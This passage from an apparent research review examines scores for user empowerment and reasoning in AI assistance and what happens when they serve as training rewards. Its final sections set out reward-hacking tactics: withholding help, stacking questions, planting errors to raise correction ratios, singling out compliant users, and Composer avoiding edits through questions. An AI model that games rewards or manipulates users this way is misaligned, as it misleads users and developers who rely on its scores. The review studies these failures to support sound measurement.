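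*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) brought the idea to language models with a method called Empower. The assistant suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion before writing more. Programmers are often annoyed when such a tool starts a suggestion well and then makes a decision they didn't want. Empower trains the assistant to stop before that point.

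The method relies on the fact that predictable text carries little empowerment. If anyone could have guessed the next few words of a program, the person typing them isn't deciding much. In symbols, let X be what the person types next and F the future text. Then

I(X; F) = H(X) − H(X | F) ≤ H(X),

where H, the entropy, is the average unpredictability in bits, and everything is conditional on the text so far. Text with low entropy therefore can't carry much control, and the assistant might as well write it.

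To build a training example, the procedure cuts a finished program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of each token that follows. It multiplies these probabilities in order and keeps the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.40. The product is 0.85 after four tokens and 0.34 after five. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

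This method imitates selected text instead of using reinforcement learning, so the program never computes a reward for the assistant's replies. It also needs no ratings. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 questions from programming contests, each with one attempted solution, right or wrong. A language model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, wrote the "human" text. The model used to judge predictability was given only the code so far, not the question.

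The link to empowerment is approximate because it assumes that the language model's probabilities resemble the programmer's and uses one observed continuation in place of an average over many. Entropy is also only an upper limit on empowerment. Predictable text therefore implies that the programmer has little control over what comes next, but the programmer may also have little control when the text is surprising.

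The paper's definition of the future also causes a problem. The state is the program text, which keeps whatever the programmer has just typed. Any surprising text therefore "influences" the future by remaining on the page, and an odd variable name counts as much as an equally surprising choice of algorithm.

### Results with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues first had language models play the programmer on 554 contest problems. The table compares Empower with whichever of the paper's other assistants solved the most problems. Those assistants included untrained ones and ones trained to write stretches of code of fixed or random length.

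| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The standard errors are about 1 to 2 percentage points, so Empower has a clear lead in every row except the fourth. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192 percent over an imitation baseline, but that is about the size of the largest gain in the paper's tables (from 9.7 to 28.2 percent), and most gains are much smaller. The comparison also doesn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so it can't show whether any of the assistants helped.

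Eighteen people then each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem alone and 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model untrained and limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower version more. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. Their ratings of how relevant the suggestions were did not differ significantly between the two.

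Empower also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less. A fairer test of the empowerment idea would compare Empower with an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions but chose where to stop differently.

The threshold was also much looser in this study, about 6 percent compared with 80 percent in the simulations. After a run of near-certain tokens, the training text could include a choice to which the model assigned a probability of only 10 percent. The assistant that people preferred had therefore learned to make some decisions for them.

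### Less typing, more control

Empower and a reward for generative activity can favor opposite behaviors. Suppose the expert who delegates boilerplate needs a 200-token program. Every fourth token is a real choice that carries 2 bits, and the rest are routine and carry 0.1 bits each. If the assistant writes the routine tokens, the expert writes only 50 tokens instead of 200, so a score that counts new content from the user falls by three quarters.

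The information in the programmer's choices also falls in total, from 115 bits to 100, but it rises from about 0.6 to 2 bits per token typed. Effective empowerment gives more weight to control that comes sooner. If each token counts 1 percent less than the one before, the discounted total rises from 49 to 79 bits, so the programmer has more control by this measure despite writing much less. Ellis and colleagues did not measure whether empowerment rose in their experiments.

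Their evaluation does make the conflict explicit. Besides the share of problems solved, they report a score that is zero for a wrong program and otherwise

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

A programmer who reads 400 tokens and writes 200 gets 0.87 for a correct program, while one who reads 600 and writes 50 gets 0.92. Writing lowers this score more per token than reading does, whereas an activity score rewards writing.

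The two approaches would conflict less if the activity score ignored routine text. A developer could use Empower's method and credit users only for text that a language model cannot easily predict. But nonsense is also hard to predict, so the score would still need a check on quality.

A user can also be very active without having much control. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reports on people who chatted with a companion called Day. One participant compared himself to a talkative podcast host, but Day's prompts cued his long turns. Another said Day "has control over the flow, because they don't stop asking questions" and wished she had more agency. These are two people's impressions, but the first participant's conversation would probably have scored highly on activity.

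In tutoring, more user control isn't always better. A good mathematics tutor brings students to the right answer whichever mistake they start with. If the future state is the student's final answer, the student's early messages barely help predict it, so the mutual information is close to zero. A tutor that let every student keep their own wrong answer would score higher.

### Control without understanding

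Empowerment doesn't measure whether a person understands the options, reasons well about them or could manage without the assistant. Someone who picks one of four trains at random scores the same 2 bits as someone who has studied the timetable. The gambler who believes that tails is due would also score high if an assistant placed every bet as instructed.

The usual calculation also assumes that the assistant will keep helping. By this measure, a programmer who has forgotten how to write a loop loses no control as long as the assistant keeps writing loops. In principle, a developer could include future states in which the assistant is gone, and the skill would then affect the score. In the study by Ellis and colleagues, participants worked alone only before using the assistants, so the study can't show whether anyone learned or forgot anything.

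Giving a person more options can even go against what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that doesn't want an assistant to stop it from having a child, even though the child will leave it with fewer choices of holiday. They also warn that someone has to choose whose empowerment to raise. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximized its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. Maximizing the sum of both raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them, but the user earned less reward across all the layouts.

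### From program text to open conversation

A grid or a cooking game has states that a program can list or observe. In a conversation, it's unclear what should count as the state. The transcript is easy to record, but the same situation can be worded in many ways. The user's beliefs or later actions would be more relevant, but the program can't observe them.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, made progress on the wording problem. Their method converts text into lists of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get similar lists. In a small grid game with varied descriptions, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that treated every wording as a new state. But they measured AI agents' control over games, websites and software tools, not users' control over a conversation with an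 assistant.

Even there, the estimates sometimes rose for the wrong reasons. One model scored well on a web task partly because it left for outside websites in 40 percent of its attempts. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they got back raised their scores as if it were control. A confused user who gets a different unhelpful reply to every request might score highly for the same reason.

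Training on such a measure in conversation could also encourage flattery. Suppose the future state is the assistant's next reply. The user has a great deal of control over that reply if the assistant agrees with whatever opinion they express, but almost none if it gives everybody the same correct explanation of coin tosses.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power over events as its user stops questioning what it says. Such a user may still choose every topic and get relevant answers, so a transcript-based score for user control could stay high even as the assistant's advice increasingly determined what the user did.

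Nobody appears to have trained a general chat assistant to maximize its users' empowerment in this sense. When Sharma and colleagues call for assistants that support empowerment, they mean accurate beliefs and actions that fit a person's values, which mutual information doesn't measure. Ellis and colleagues expect their method to work for writing and for navigating applications, but they tested it only on contest-style programming problems.

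Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a more modest use, monitoring a deployed system's logs. They would compare how often users achieve their goals with how often the same sessions would satisfy a goal picked at random. If users succeed 80 percent of the time and chance would give 25 percent, their goals are clearly affecting what happens. The comparison requires someone to label users' goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against using the comparison as a reward, because training on the measurement would corrupt it.

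## Does the score measure reasoning?

A program can record which train a user booked, but it can't record what they were thinking. A score for the user's reasoning is always an inference from the messages they chose to type. Whether that inference is sound is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a score measures the quality it is named after. A developer who uses the score as a reward has to assume that:

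- what users type reflects what they think;
- a judge can grade it;
- the grade predicts something that matters, such as what users can do later;
- simulated users respond to replies as real people would;
- all of this holds for different people and tasks.

There is some evidence on each assumption, but nobody appears to have tested all of them on the same score.

### Thinking that doesn't reach the chat

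Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the fraction experiments, recorded far more than messages in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They gave 77 people, recruited at two universities, an assistant built on GPT-4 and instructed to make plausible errors and defend them. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarizing a science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's work. For the ranking, they measured it as how much worse people did with the assistant than without it.

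A browser extension logged scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting and any pause of more than three seconds. A program then cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar windows. Of the 54 groups that passed consistency checks, 18 were associated with significantly high or low overreliance. The researchers examined typical windows from those 18 groups by hand and described five patterns.

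| Behaviour | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted 5–6 long passages a minute, unedited | Pasted 1–3, sometimes revising them |
| Starting (article, trip) | No typical pattern | Scrolled slowly through the task first |
| Consulting (ranking) | Went back to the assistant for each item | Read its answer once, then ranked alone |
| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and pasted a large block | Made small changes in specific places |
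| Pausing (ranking) | Stopped for a long time, then wrote to the assistant | No typical pattern |

These patterns are tentative. Every window had the participant's score for the whole task, so many windows from a few people can look like more evidence than they are. Liu and colleagues also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

The patterns still show why a user's silence in the chat is ambiguous. Some of the people who overrelied least did much of their thinking away from the assistant. A few wrote most of the summary themselves and borrowed some of the assistant's sentences, and others had an outline in mind before they asked for anything. A score based on the chat would miss this work. Speed is also ambiguous, since several clicks in ten seconds might come from someone copying a ranking item by item or from someone who has read the advice and made up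 their mind. Some people paused while reading the task carefully, but others paused and went on to accept the assistant's errors.

Those last people are the hardest case for a score based on visible reasoning. After pausing, they asked follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", which is a reasoned objection and would probably count as constructive on the ICAP scale. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the assistant until "it convinced me". Only nine people showed this pattern, and the assistant was instructed never to back down, so these cases don't show that objecting leads to overreliance. But these users typed more reasoning than someone who quietly checked a fact elsewhere, and they gave worse answers.

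Short prompts are ambiguous too. *From Dialogue to Task*, a study of university students using assistants built into their coursework, compared two groups whose messages were all generic enough to count as passive. One group wrote their own requests, and the other only clicked buttons that sent a ready-made message. The first group went back from the chat to their task 1.39 times on average, and the second 0.95 times. The passive label therefore covered students who behaved differently afterwards.

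A reply can also change how much of their thinking people write down without changing how much they think. As a simple model, suppose

Φ = a + b·R + v,

where R is how much the user reasons, a and b depend on the person and the task, and v is the extra reasoning they type because the reply asked for it. Take a user with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5 who reasons equally hard after two replies, at R = 0.6. The first reply gives an answer, so v = 0 and Φ = 0.4. The second gives the same answer and adds "Explain why this works", and the user types out what they had already worked out. If v = 0.2, Φ is now 0.6. GRPO cancels a, as it does the opening score, but it treats the difference of 0.2 as a gain.

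Asking people to think aloud might be a way to measure R separately, but Liu and colleagues ran into problems when they tried it in pilot tests. Some participants stopped talking when unsupervised, and talking under supervision added to their mental load.

### How well graders agree

Even when users type out their reasoning, a judge has to recognize it. In *From Dialogue to Task*, GPT-5.5 and two researchers independently labelled 200 conversations as passive, active, constructive, interactive or off-task. They then discussed disagreements, revised the instructions and repeated the process until agreement passed thresholds set in advance. Agreement reached this way is inflated, so a better measure comes from a fresh set of 200 conversations that one of the researchers labelled without seeing the model's answers. On this set, Cohen's kappa (κ) ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 across the separate labels,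 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the first set, the graders disagreed mostly about whether a request was generic or specific and about what counted as a student's own reasoning. The second distinction matters most when the score is used as a reward. Researchers also reviewed the 262 conversations where GPT-5.5's reported confidence was lower. They changed 35 labels, mostly from active to constructive or the reverse.

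Two larger projects grade the assistant's side of the conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) turns 26 collections of criteria, including HumanAgencyBench, into 809 tests. Each test checks for a behaviour, such as inviting the user to weigh up their options. A simulated user talks to the assistant for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judges whether the behaviour occurred.

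Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, relied on clinicians instead. Three experts in clinical psychology wrote a scheme with 20 attributes, of which five describe the user's message, ten describe the assistant's reply and five are warning flags. The reply attributes include whether the assistant jumps to a solution and whether it asks open questions. Trained reviewers from graduate programmes then applied the scheme to five models' responses to messages from real counselling conversations. They practised on shared examples, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and tried again. The researchers dropped one of the seven reviewers, whose agreement with the experts had fallen.

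| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *From Dialogue to Task* | GPT-5.5 and a researcher | κ 0.65–0.83 |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | The same judge, three times on the same conversations | All three agreed in 82.5% of cases; κ 0.73 |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | The judge and the majority of outside experts | 83.3%; κ 0.67 |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Outside experts with one another, on four tests | 44–73%; Krippendorff's α 0.12–0.54 |
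| Badawi and colleagues | Six reviewers and the experts who wrote the scheme | 78.8%; κ 0.65 for user messages, 0.67 for replies |
| Badawi and colleagues | Reviewers with one another | 75.6% |

Krippendorff's α is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The clinicians' percentages are somewhat inflated, because some neighbouring scores counted as a match on six of the 20 attributes. In ImpactBench, the judge was less consistent about desirable behaviour, reaching the same verdict all three times in 75 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for harmful behaviour. A reward for supporting a user's thinking would mostly require judging desirable behaviour.

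The disagreement among the outside experts is more serious than the judge's inconsistency. The evidence covers only four tests, but it suggests that qualified people can read the same conversation and criterion and still disagree about whether the behaviour occurred. A majority vote hides this disagreement, and a better judge model wouldn't resolve it, because there may be no agreed answer for the model to match.

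Conversations that change direction are particularly hard to grade with a yes or no. In one ImpactBench example, a simulated user was choosing between their current job and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare the two, then told the increasingly frustrated user to turn the offer down. Finally, it said it had been too certain and went back to discussing trade-offs. The benchmark has written rules for weighing conflicting evidence in such cases, so the verdict depends partly on those rules.

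High agreement can also hide many errors when reasoning is rare. Chen and colleagues found that only about 5 percent of user messages in the coding and writing chats they studied were constructive. Suppose a judge recognizes 80 percent of such messages and wrongly labels 5 percent of the others as constructive. In 10,000 messages with 490 constructive ones, it will correctly label 392 as constructive and wrongly label about 476 others the same way. It will be right about 94 percent of all messages, but wrong about more than half of those it labels constructive.

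### When the label doesn't fit the measurement

Graders can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Seven of the ImpactBench tests check whether assistants avoid imposing their own judgment on a user's planning. All ten models failed in every one of 420 conversations. The models may all impose their judgment under pressure, or the criteria may count ordinary help with planning as an intrusion. Finding out would require reading the criteria alongside the transcripts. Because every model scored zero, the tests can't distinguish a better assistant from a worse one. They would also be useless as rewards, since every attempt would get the same score.

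"Cognitive atrophy" is a more basic case of an overstated name. Badawi and colleagues use it for patterns in an assistant's replies that might shift thinking from the user to the assistant, and they state that they did not measure atrophy in users. The users' messages came from recorded counselling conversations, so they couldn't change in response to the models' replies. The finding that atrophy patterns grow over ten turns means that the models' replies became more directive or asked fewer open questions.

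Their overall index also mixes several qualities:

Atrophy Risk Index = (D + E + R + F) / 4.

D covers habits that may create dependence, such as solving the problem for the user. E covers empathy, R covers style and safety, and F is the share of warning flags. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If a reply matches the user's feelings better and E falls by 0.4, the index falls by 0.1, even if the reply leaves the user no more to work out. The best and worst of the five models differed by about that much on single messages, scoring 0.52 and 0.61. Empathy matters in counselling, but a developer who used this index to reward users' thinking would also be rewarding empathy.

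### Whether the grade predicts anything

*From Dialogue to Task* has the most direct evidence on whether a user-side label predicts anything. The data came from 1,681 students in 40 courses who wrote practice questions and reviewed and answered each other's. The main test covered 98 multiple-choice questions by students who had written to the assistant in their own words. Fellow students rated these questions from 1 to 5.

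After statistical adjustments, questions from constructive or interactive conversations averaged 4.33 and those from passive or active ones 4.08. The difference of 0.25 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.47, so it could be close to zero or about half a point. When the researchers averaged each question's ratings before comparing the groups, the difference was 0.22 and the interval just included zero. Ratings for correctness, wording, answer options and explanation were all higher for questions from constructive or interactive conversations, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The number of times students returned from the chat to their task had no clear relation to question quality, which supports grading what students wrote rather than counting their actions.

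The result is encouraging but leaves the main question open. The students had the assistant while they worked, and nobody tested what they could do without it. The label also overlaps with the outcome, because "interactive" includes revising after feedback and applying the assistant's suggestions. A student's question may improve because the suggestions were good, even if the student thought little about them.

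The students who reasoned in the chat may also have been stronger or more motivated to begin with. The analysis adjusted for authors' earlier ratings, the order of submission and the course, but not for motivation. An invented example shows how much that could matter. Half of a class is motivated and scores 80 on a test, and the other half scores 60. Motivated students reason visibly in 60 percent of their conversations and the others in 20 percent, but the reasoning has no effect on the test. Three quarters of the conversations with visible reasoning then come from motivated students, compared with a third of the rest. The average test score is 75 for conversations with visible reasoning and about 67 for the rest, and this gap of about 8 points is due entirely to motivation.

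The same problem affects comparisons between people who delegate and people who don't. Liu and colleagues point out that those who copy an answer may know less about the subject, care less about the task or not realize that assistants make mistakes. They may also be short of time. In this study, the researchers made the task hard enough that participants would need the assistant to finish, and warned them that not using it could reduce their pay. Copying a summary after a quick look was a fairly sensible response to those conditions.

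Selection can also arise after the conversation, when some students give up. *From Dialogue to Task* examined 259 wrong answers to practice questions and checked whether the student consulted the assistant within the next 30 seconds. The odds of trying again were about 63 percent lower for those who did. Among students who tried again, the odds of a right answer were 2.8 times as high after a chat, but the chat may have put off the most confused students, which would inflate this figure. Across all students, including those who gave up, the odds of reaching a right answer were 1.7 times as high after a chat, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.7, so there may have been no benefit.

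### How realistic simulated users are

A score that worked for real students could still mislead a developer who trains with simulated ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked ten experts within the project to rate how realistic the simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 5, was in 86 conversations. The average rating was 3.07 out of 4, and the experts considered 81 percent somewhat or very realistic. But the simulated users had secret instructions to make the assistant fail, and the experts thought they applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 percent of the conversations. Rating conversations one at a time can't show whether the collection contains far more stubborn people than an assistant normally meets, because each conversation could still plausibly have come from a real person.

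Making messages look more human may also have little effect. ImpactBench adds typing errors and odd capitalization to the simulated user's messages. In a follow-up test, the assistant failed in 19 of 36 conversations with these edits and 18 of 36 without them.

Simulated users do worse when compared with what particular people actually did. In Yang and colleagues' chess test, for example, GPT-5.4 imitated real players poorly, though that test concerned chess moves. The reward depends on how much a user reasons after a reply, and none of these studies gives real and simulated users the same reply and compares the amount of reasoning that follows.

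The evidence is better on how training with an unrealistic user affects an assistant. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, observe that the simulated users in training are nearly always cooperative and complete, while real people leave things out. To imitate this, they gave each sentence in the simulated user's replies a fixed chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The simulated user had the same information and goals as before and wasn't told what had been removed. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model completed.

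| Training with GRPO | Shop service, full replies | Shop service, 40% hidden | Bookings, full replies | Bookings, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| With full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| With 40% hidden | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

The model trained with full replies lost 11 to 13 percentage points when sentences were missing from the replies. Training with a user who gave less complete replies didn't fix this (last row). Telling the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but success hardly changed. Bao and colleagues did better with a method in which the assistant writes down what it needs and what is still missing. The method then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. With 40 percent of sentences hidden, that version completed 81.5 percent of the bookings.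 So making the simulated user more realistic isn't enough if the training method can't make use of the incomplete replies.

The choice of language model for the simulated user also had unstable effects. An exploratory test compared assistants trained with a smaller model as the user and assistants trained with a larger one. After four passes through the training data, each did better with the user model it had trained with. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

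Both the complete and the incomplete users here were simulated, and hiding sentences at random only crudely imitates a person who writes little. But the method does illustrate a problem with scoring visible reasoning, because removing text doesn't change what the user thinks, knows or wants, yet a score that counts typed reasons would fall by roughly 40 percent. A simulated user that always answers questions has the opposite fault, because tests with it can't show that many real people would have ignored the question or left.

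### From one task to another

The share of conversations with visible reasoning varies widely with what people are doing. In *From Dialogue to Task*, 41 percent of conversations about writing a question were constructive or interactive, compared with 19 percent of those about reviewing someone else's question and 10 percent of those about answering practice questions. Each activity had a separate assistant with its own instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of the task from that of the assistant. But a student checking a single right answer has less to explain than one defending a draft, even if both are thinking equally hard.

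Behavioural signs may be just as specific to the tasks and people studied. Liu and colleagues found that frequent copying was a sign of overreliance in trip planning, while a long pause was a sign of it only in the ranking task. Their participants were about 22 on average, and the data for the ICAP study also came from students. Someone writing in a second language, or typing on a phone at work, may think just as hard but write much less.

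Comparing attempts at the same conversation removes fixed differences between people and tasks, but those differences remain when a company compares average scores between products or groups of users. This comparison also doesn't help if fluent writers respond to a type of reply with written explanations but other users find it tiresome, because v in the simple model above then depends on both the reply and the person.

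### What a validation study would need

A study that tested the score properly would randomly assign people to different replies, score what they wrote, and later test them without the assistant. Random assignment would keep differences between people who delegate and people who don't from biasing the results. The later test would show whether replies that raised the score also helped the user. Separate studies have already used each of these methods, and the fraction experiments combined randomly assigned access to AI with an unaided test.

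Even a randomized study would have to compare the groups rather than correlate people's scores with their test results, because within each group, people who wrote more reasoning would still differ in other ways from those who wrote less. At least one group should get a type of reply that increases writing without obviously increasing thought. In a lesson on fractions, for example, one group could get worked answers, another could get the same answers with a request to explain them, and a third could have to attempt each problem before getting help.

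Suppose the groups' average reasoning scores were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and they solved 60, 60 and 70 percent of new problems a week later. A reward based on the score would favour asking users for explanations, as in the second group, although only the third group, which was asked for attempts, did better on the test. The score would look more credible if explaining also raised the test result. With only three types of reply, scores and test results could easily agree by chance, so a convincing study would need more types of reply, tested across several subjects.

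The study would also need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level. The analysis would have to include everyone assigned to a group, even those who stopped answering, because a reply that drives away struggling users can make the remaining users look better. Graders should not know which reply a user received, and at least two people should grade enough of the same messages to show where they disagree.

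The researchers could then give simulated users the same openings and replies. If the simulated users ranked the replies differently from real people, the score would be unsafe for training with simulated users, even if it worked well for real people.

Outside lessons, the later test would have to measure something else. For advice or summaries, researchers could plant errors, as Liu and colleagues did, and check whether people catch them. For a request like the Polish letter, they would first have to decide what the user's extra reasoning was supposed to achieve.

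## What a model learns when the score is the reward

A validation study tests a score on the kinds of reply that assistants already give. Training then shifts the replies toward whatever raises the score most, including tactics too rare to affect the study. A score can therefore track users' reasoning well in ordinary conversations but stop doing so once a developer trains a model to raise it.

### How a good measure goes bad

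The simple model from the last section shows how this can happen. It was Φ = a + b·R + v, where R is how much the user reasons and v is the extra reasoning they type because the reply asked for it. Let b be 0.5. Suppose that across an existing assistant's replies, R has a standard deviation of 0.2 and v, which is unrelated to R, has one of 0.05. The score's correlation with reasoning is then

0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.9,

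which would look excellent in a validation study. Now suppose the policy finds a way of demanding explanations that adds 0.4 to v. A reply that raised R from 0.6 to its maximum of 1 would add only 0.2 to the score, so training favours the demand.

Meta had a similar problem when it rewarded its chatbot for replies likely to get a heart, which users give to about 1 message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts. For ten versions of the chatbot that had not been optimized for hearts, the model's average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. The researchers then used the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. With the higher of two weights on the heart reward, hearts rose by 28 percent in a live test, but the helpfulness and safety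 scores fell. When the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, the chatbot repeatedly added closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a model can easily get one by saying goodbye. The predictions of hearts were accurate, but getting a heart no longer meant that the reply was good.

### Predictions from the definitions

Nobody appears to have trained a general assistant on a score for its users' reasoning and then checked for reward hacking. The strategies below are therefore predictions based on how the scores are defined, with related evidence where it exists.

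The policy could learn to withhold help, because generative activity counts only what the conversation doesn't already contain. Suppose a repair takes five steps and the user's message lists all five. The user gets credit for one step if the assistant had already given four, but for four steps if it had given only one. The policy can therefore raise the score by saying less, even if the user knew all five steps from the start.

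A model could also end every reply with several questions, because the user's answers add text that a judge may count as reasoning. The science tutor trained by Wang and colleagues shows hints of this. When a child asks why the sky is blue, the tutor asks whether the child has noticed the sky at sunset, what colour it is then and why it might change. The other published example also contains two questions. These are only two selected replies, but part of the tutor's reward favoured rhetorical questions.

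An assistant could get long answers with little thought behind them by asking users to restate each explanation in their own words, which counts as constructive under ICAP, or to list the pros and cons of a choice they have already made. Training would also tend to favor requests whose answers the judge wrongly labels as reasoning, so the judge's error rate in ordinary chats would understate its error rate in chats with the trained assistant.

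If a policy is rewarded for the user's reasoned objections, it can score higher by leaving an argument unsettled. A gambler who believes that tails is due keeps adding to the score as he objects, but stops once a good explanation persuades him. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a paper on training a tutor model for medical students, reports a similar failure with an early, general reward for teaching quality. When a student drew a dangerous medical conclusion, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided the correction, apparently to stay pleasant.

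Planting errors is the easiest way to exploit the corrective response ratio, which divides the user's corrections by the assistant's influences. With 1 correction in 10 influences, the ratio is 0.1. If the policy replaces four sound influences with obvious errors and the user corrects them all, the ratio rises to 0.5 (5/10), or to 0.83 (5/6) if rejected errors don't count as influences. The user has learned nothing from the four extra corrections. If the user misses one of the errors, the ratio is still 0.4 when rejected errors count as influences, and the user now believes something false.

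*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes better measures, which treat good and bad advice separately. One compares how often people are right before and after seeing the AI's advice, in cases where that advice is wrong. Someone who is right in 7 of 10 such cases beforehand and 5 afterwards scores −0.2. Another measures how often people keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. Neither gives credit for rejecting good advice. But a model that chooses its own errors could raise the second measure by making them so obvious that nobody would follow them. To prevent this, the developer would have to choose the errors in advance.

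The policy could also learn to treat users differently according to how they respond. Suppose persistent questioning raises the score by 0.3 with the 10 percent of users who answer dutifully and lowers it by 0.3 with everyone else. Questioning everyone changes the average score by 0.03 − 0.27 = −0.24. Questioning only the dutiful users raises it by 0.03, so training rewards the policy for distinguishing the two groups. Because GRPO compares attempts within the same conversation, the advantage in a dutiful user's conversation is just as large when such users are rare, although those conversations occur less often in training.

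### A counselling model that stacked its questions

The closest evidence on questions comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026). They trained an open Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters to write a counsellor's next reply, using 10,000 samples from real conversations. The reward came from a preference model trained on clinical psychologists' judgments. To check whether the replies really improved, they used a separate benchmark, MindEval, in which one language model plays the patient for ten turns and another grades the counsellor from 1 to 6.

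They compared training on this reward alone with a method they call Dynalize. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies and looks for flaws in the ones the reward model scores highly. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A judge checks every new reply against the list, and each match lowers the policy's reward by 0.5 points. The program drops a penalty when the sampled replies no longer trigger it.

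| Training | Best MindEval score | MindEval score near the end | Reward-model score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

When training used only the reward model, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The score for natural, unformulaic communication fell the most, from 3.29 to 2.52. The patterns behind this drop included asking two or more questions in a single reply and asking questions that offered the patient a menu of options. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent.

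In one example, a patient says that his wife made him smile when they had ice cream after her dentist's appointment. The model trained on the reward alone produces a question about what she was like "on that first date", which he never mentioned, and then another about whether he would rather discuss his family or something else. The model trained with penalties produces a question about whether the ice cream was at a special place or just spontaneous. This reply is much better, though it still offers two options.

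After training without penalties, more than 90 percent of replies matched at least one of the 20 patterns on the list, and the average reply matched over four. With penalties, the average was under two. This comparison favours the penalized model because it had trained against the same list and judge. MindEval is a more independent test, but the language model that proposed the penalties also played the patient and graded the conversations. No human graded them, but two other graders found gaps between the two models of 0.46 and 0.64 near the end, compared with 0.45 from the original grader.

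Baldo and colleagues then tested whether longer training conversations would help. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model could detect when the policy repeated itself. The benchmark score again rose and then fell when training included no penalties, and both kinds of question reappeared. This result matters for user-side scores, which also need conversations with several turns.

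The reward in these experiments measured what psychologists preferred, not how much patients reasoned. The policy stacked questions even though the reward gave no direct credit for patients' answers. A reward for reasoning would give that credit, so I expect it would lead the policy to stack questions at least as much.

But such questions are not always clearly a flaw. The stated reason for penalising option menus is that they shift "the cognitive burden of direction-setting onto the member", yet a reward for user autonomy could favour that shift. In the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues, a reply was less disempowering because it asked a hungry user what sounded more doable. Whoever writes the penalties has to decide when handing back a choice is respectful and when it is a trick.

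Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a clearer example of a model asking questions to avoid work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains Composer on real users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward included no penalty for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing fell sharply until the company noticed and changed the reward. The questions may have led users to say more about what they wanted, so a score for user activity could have risen as the problem got worse.

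### Singling out users

An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, shows how a model can learn to treat vulnerable people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used the best-rated conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated as negative ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

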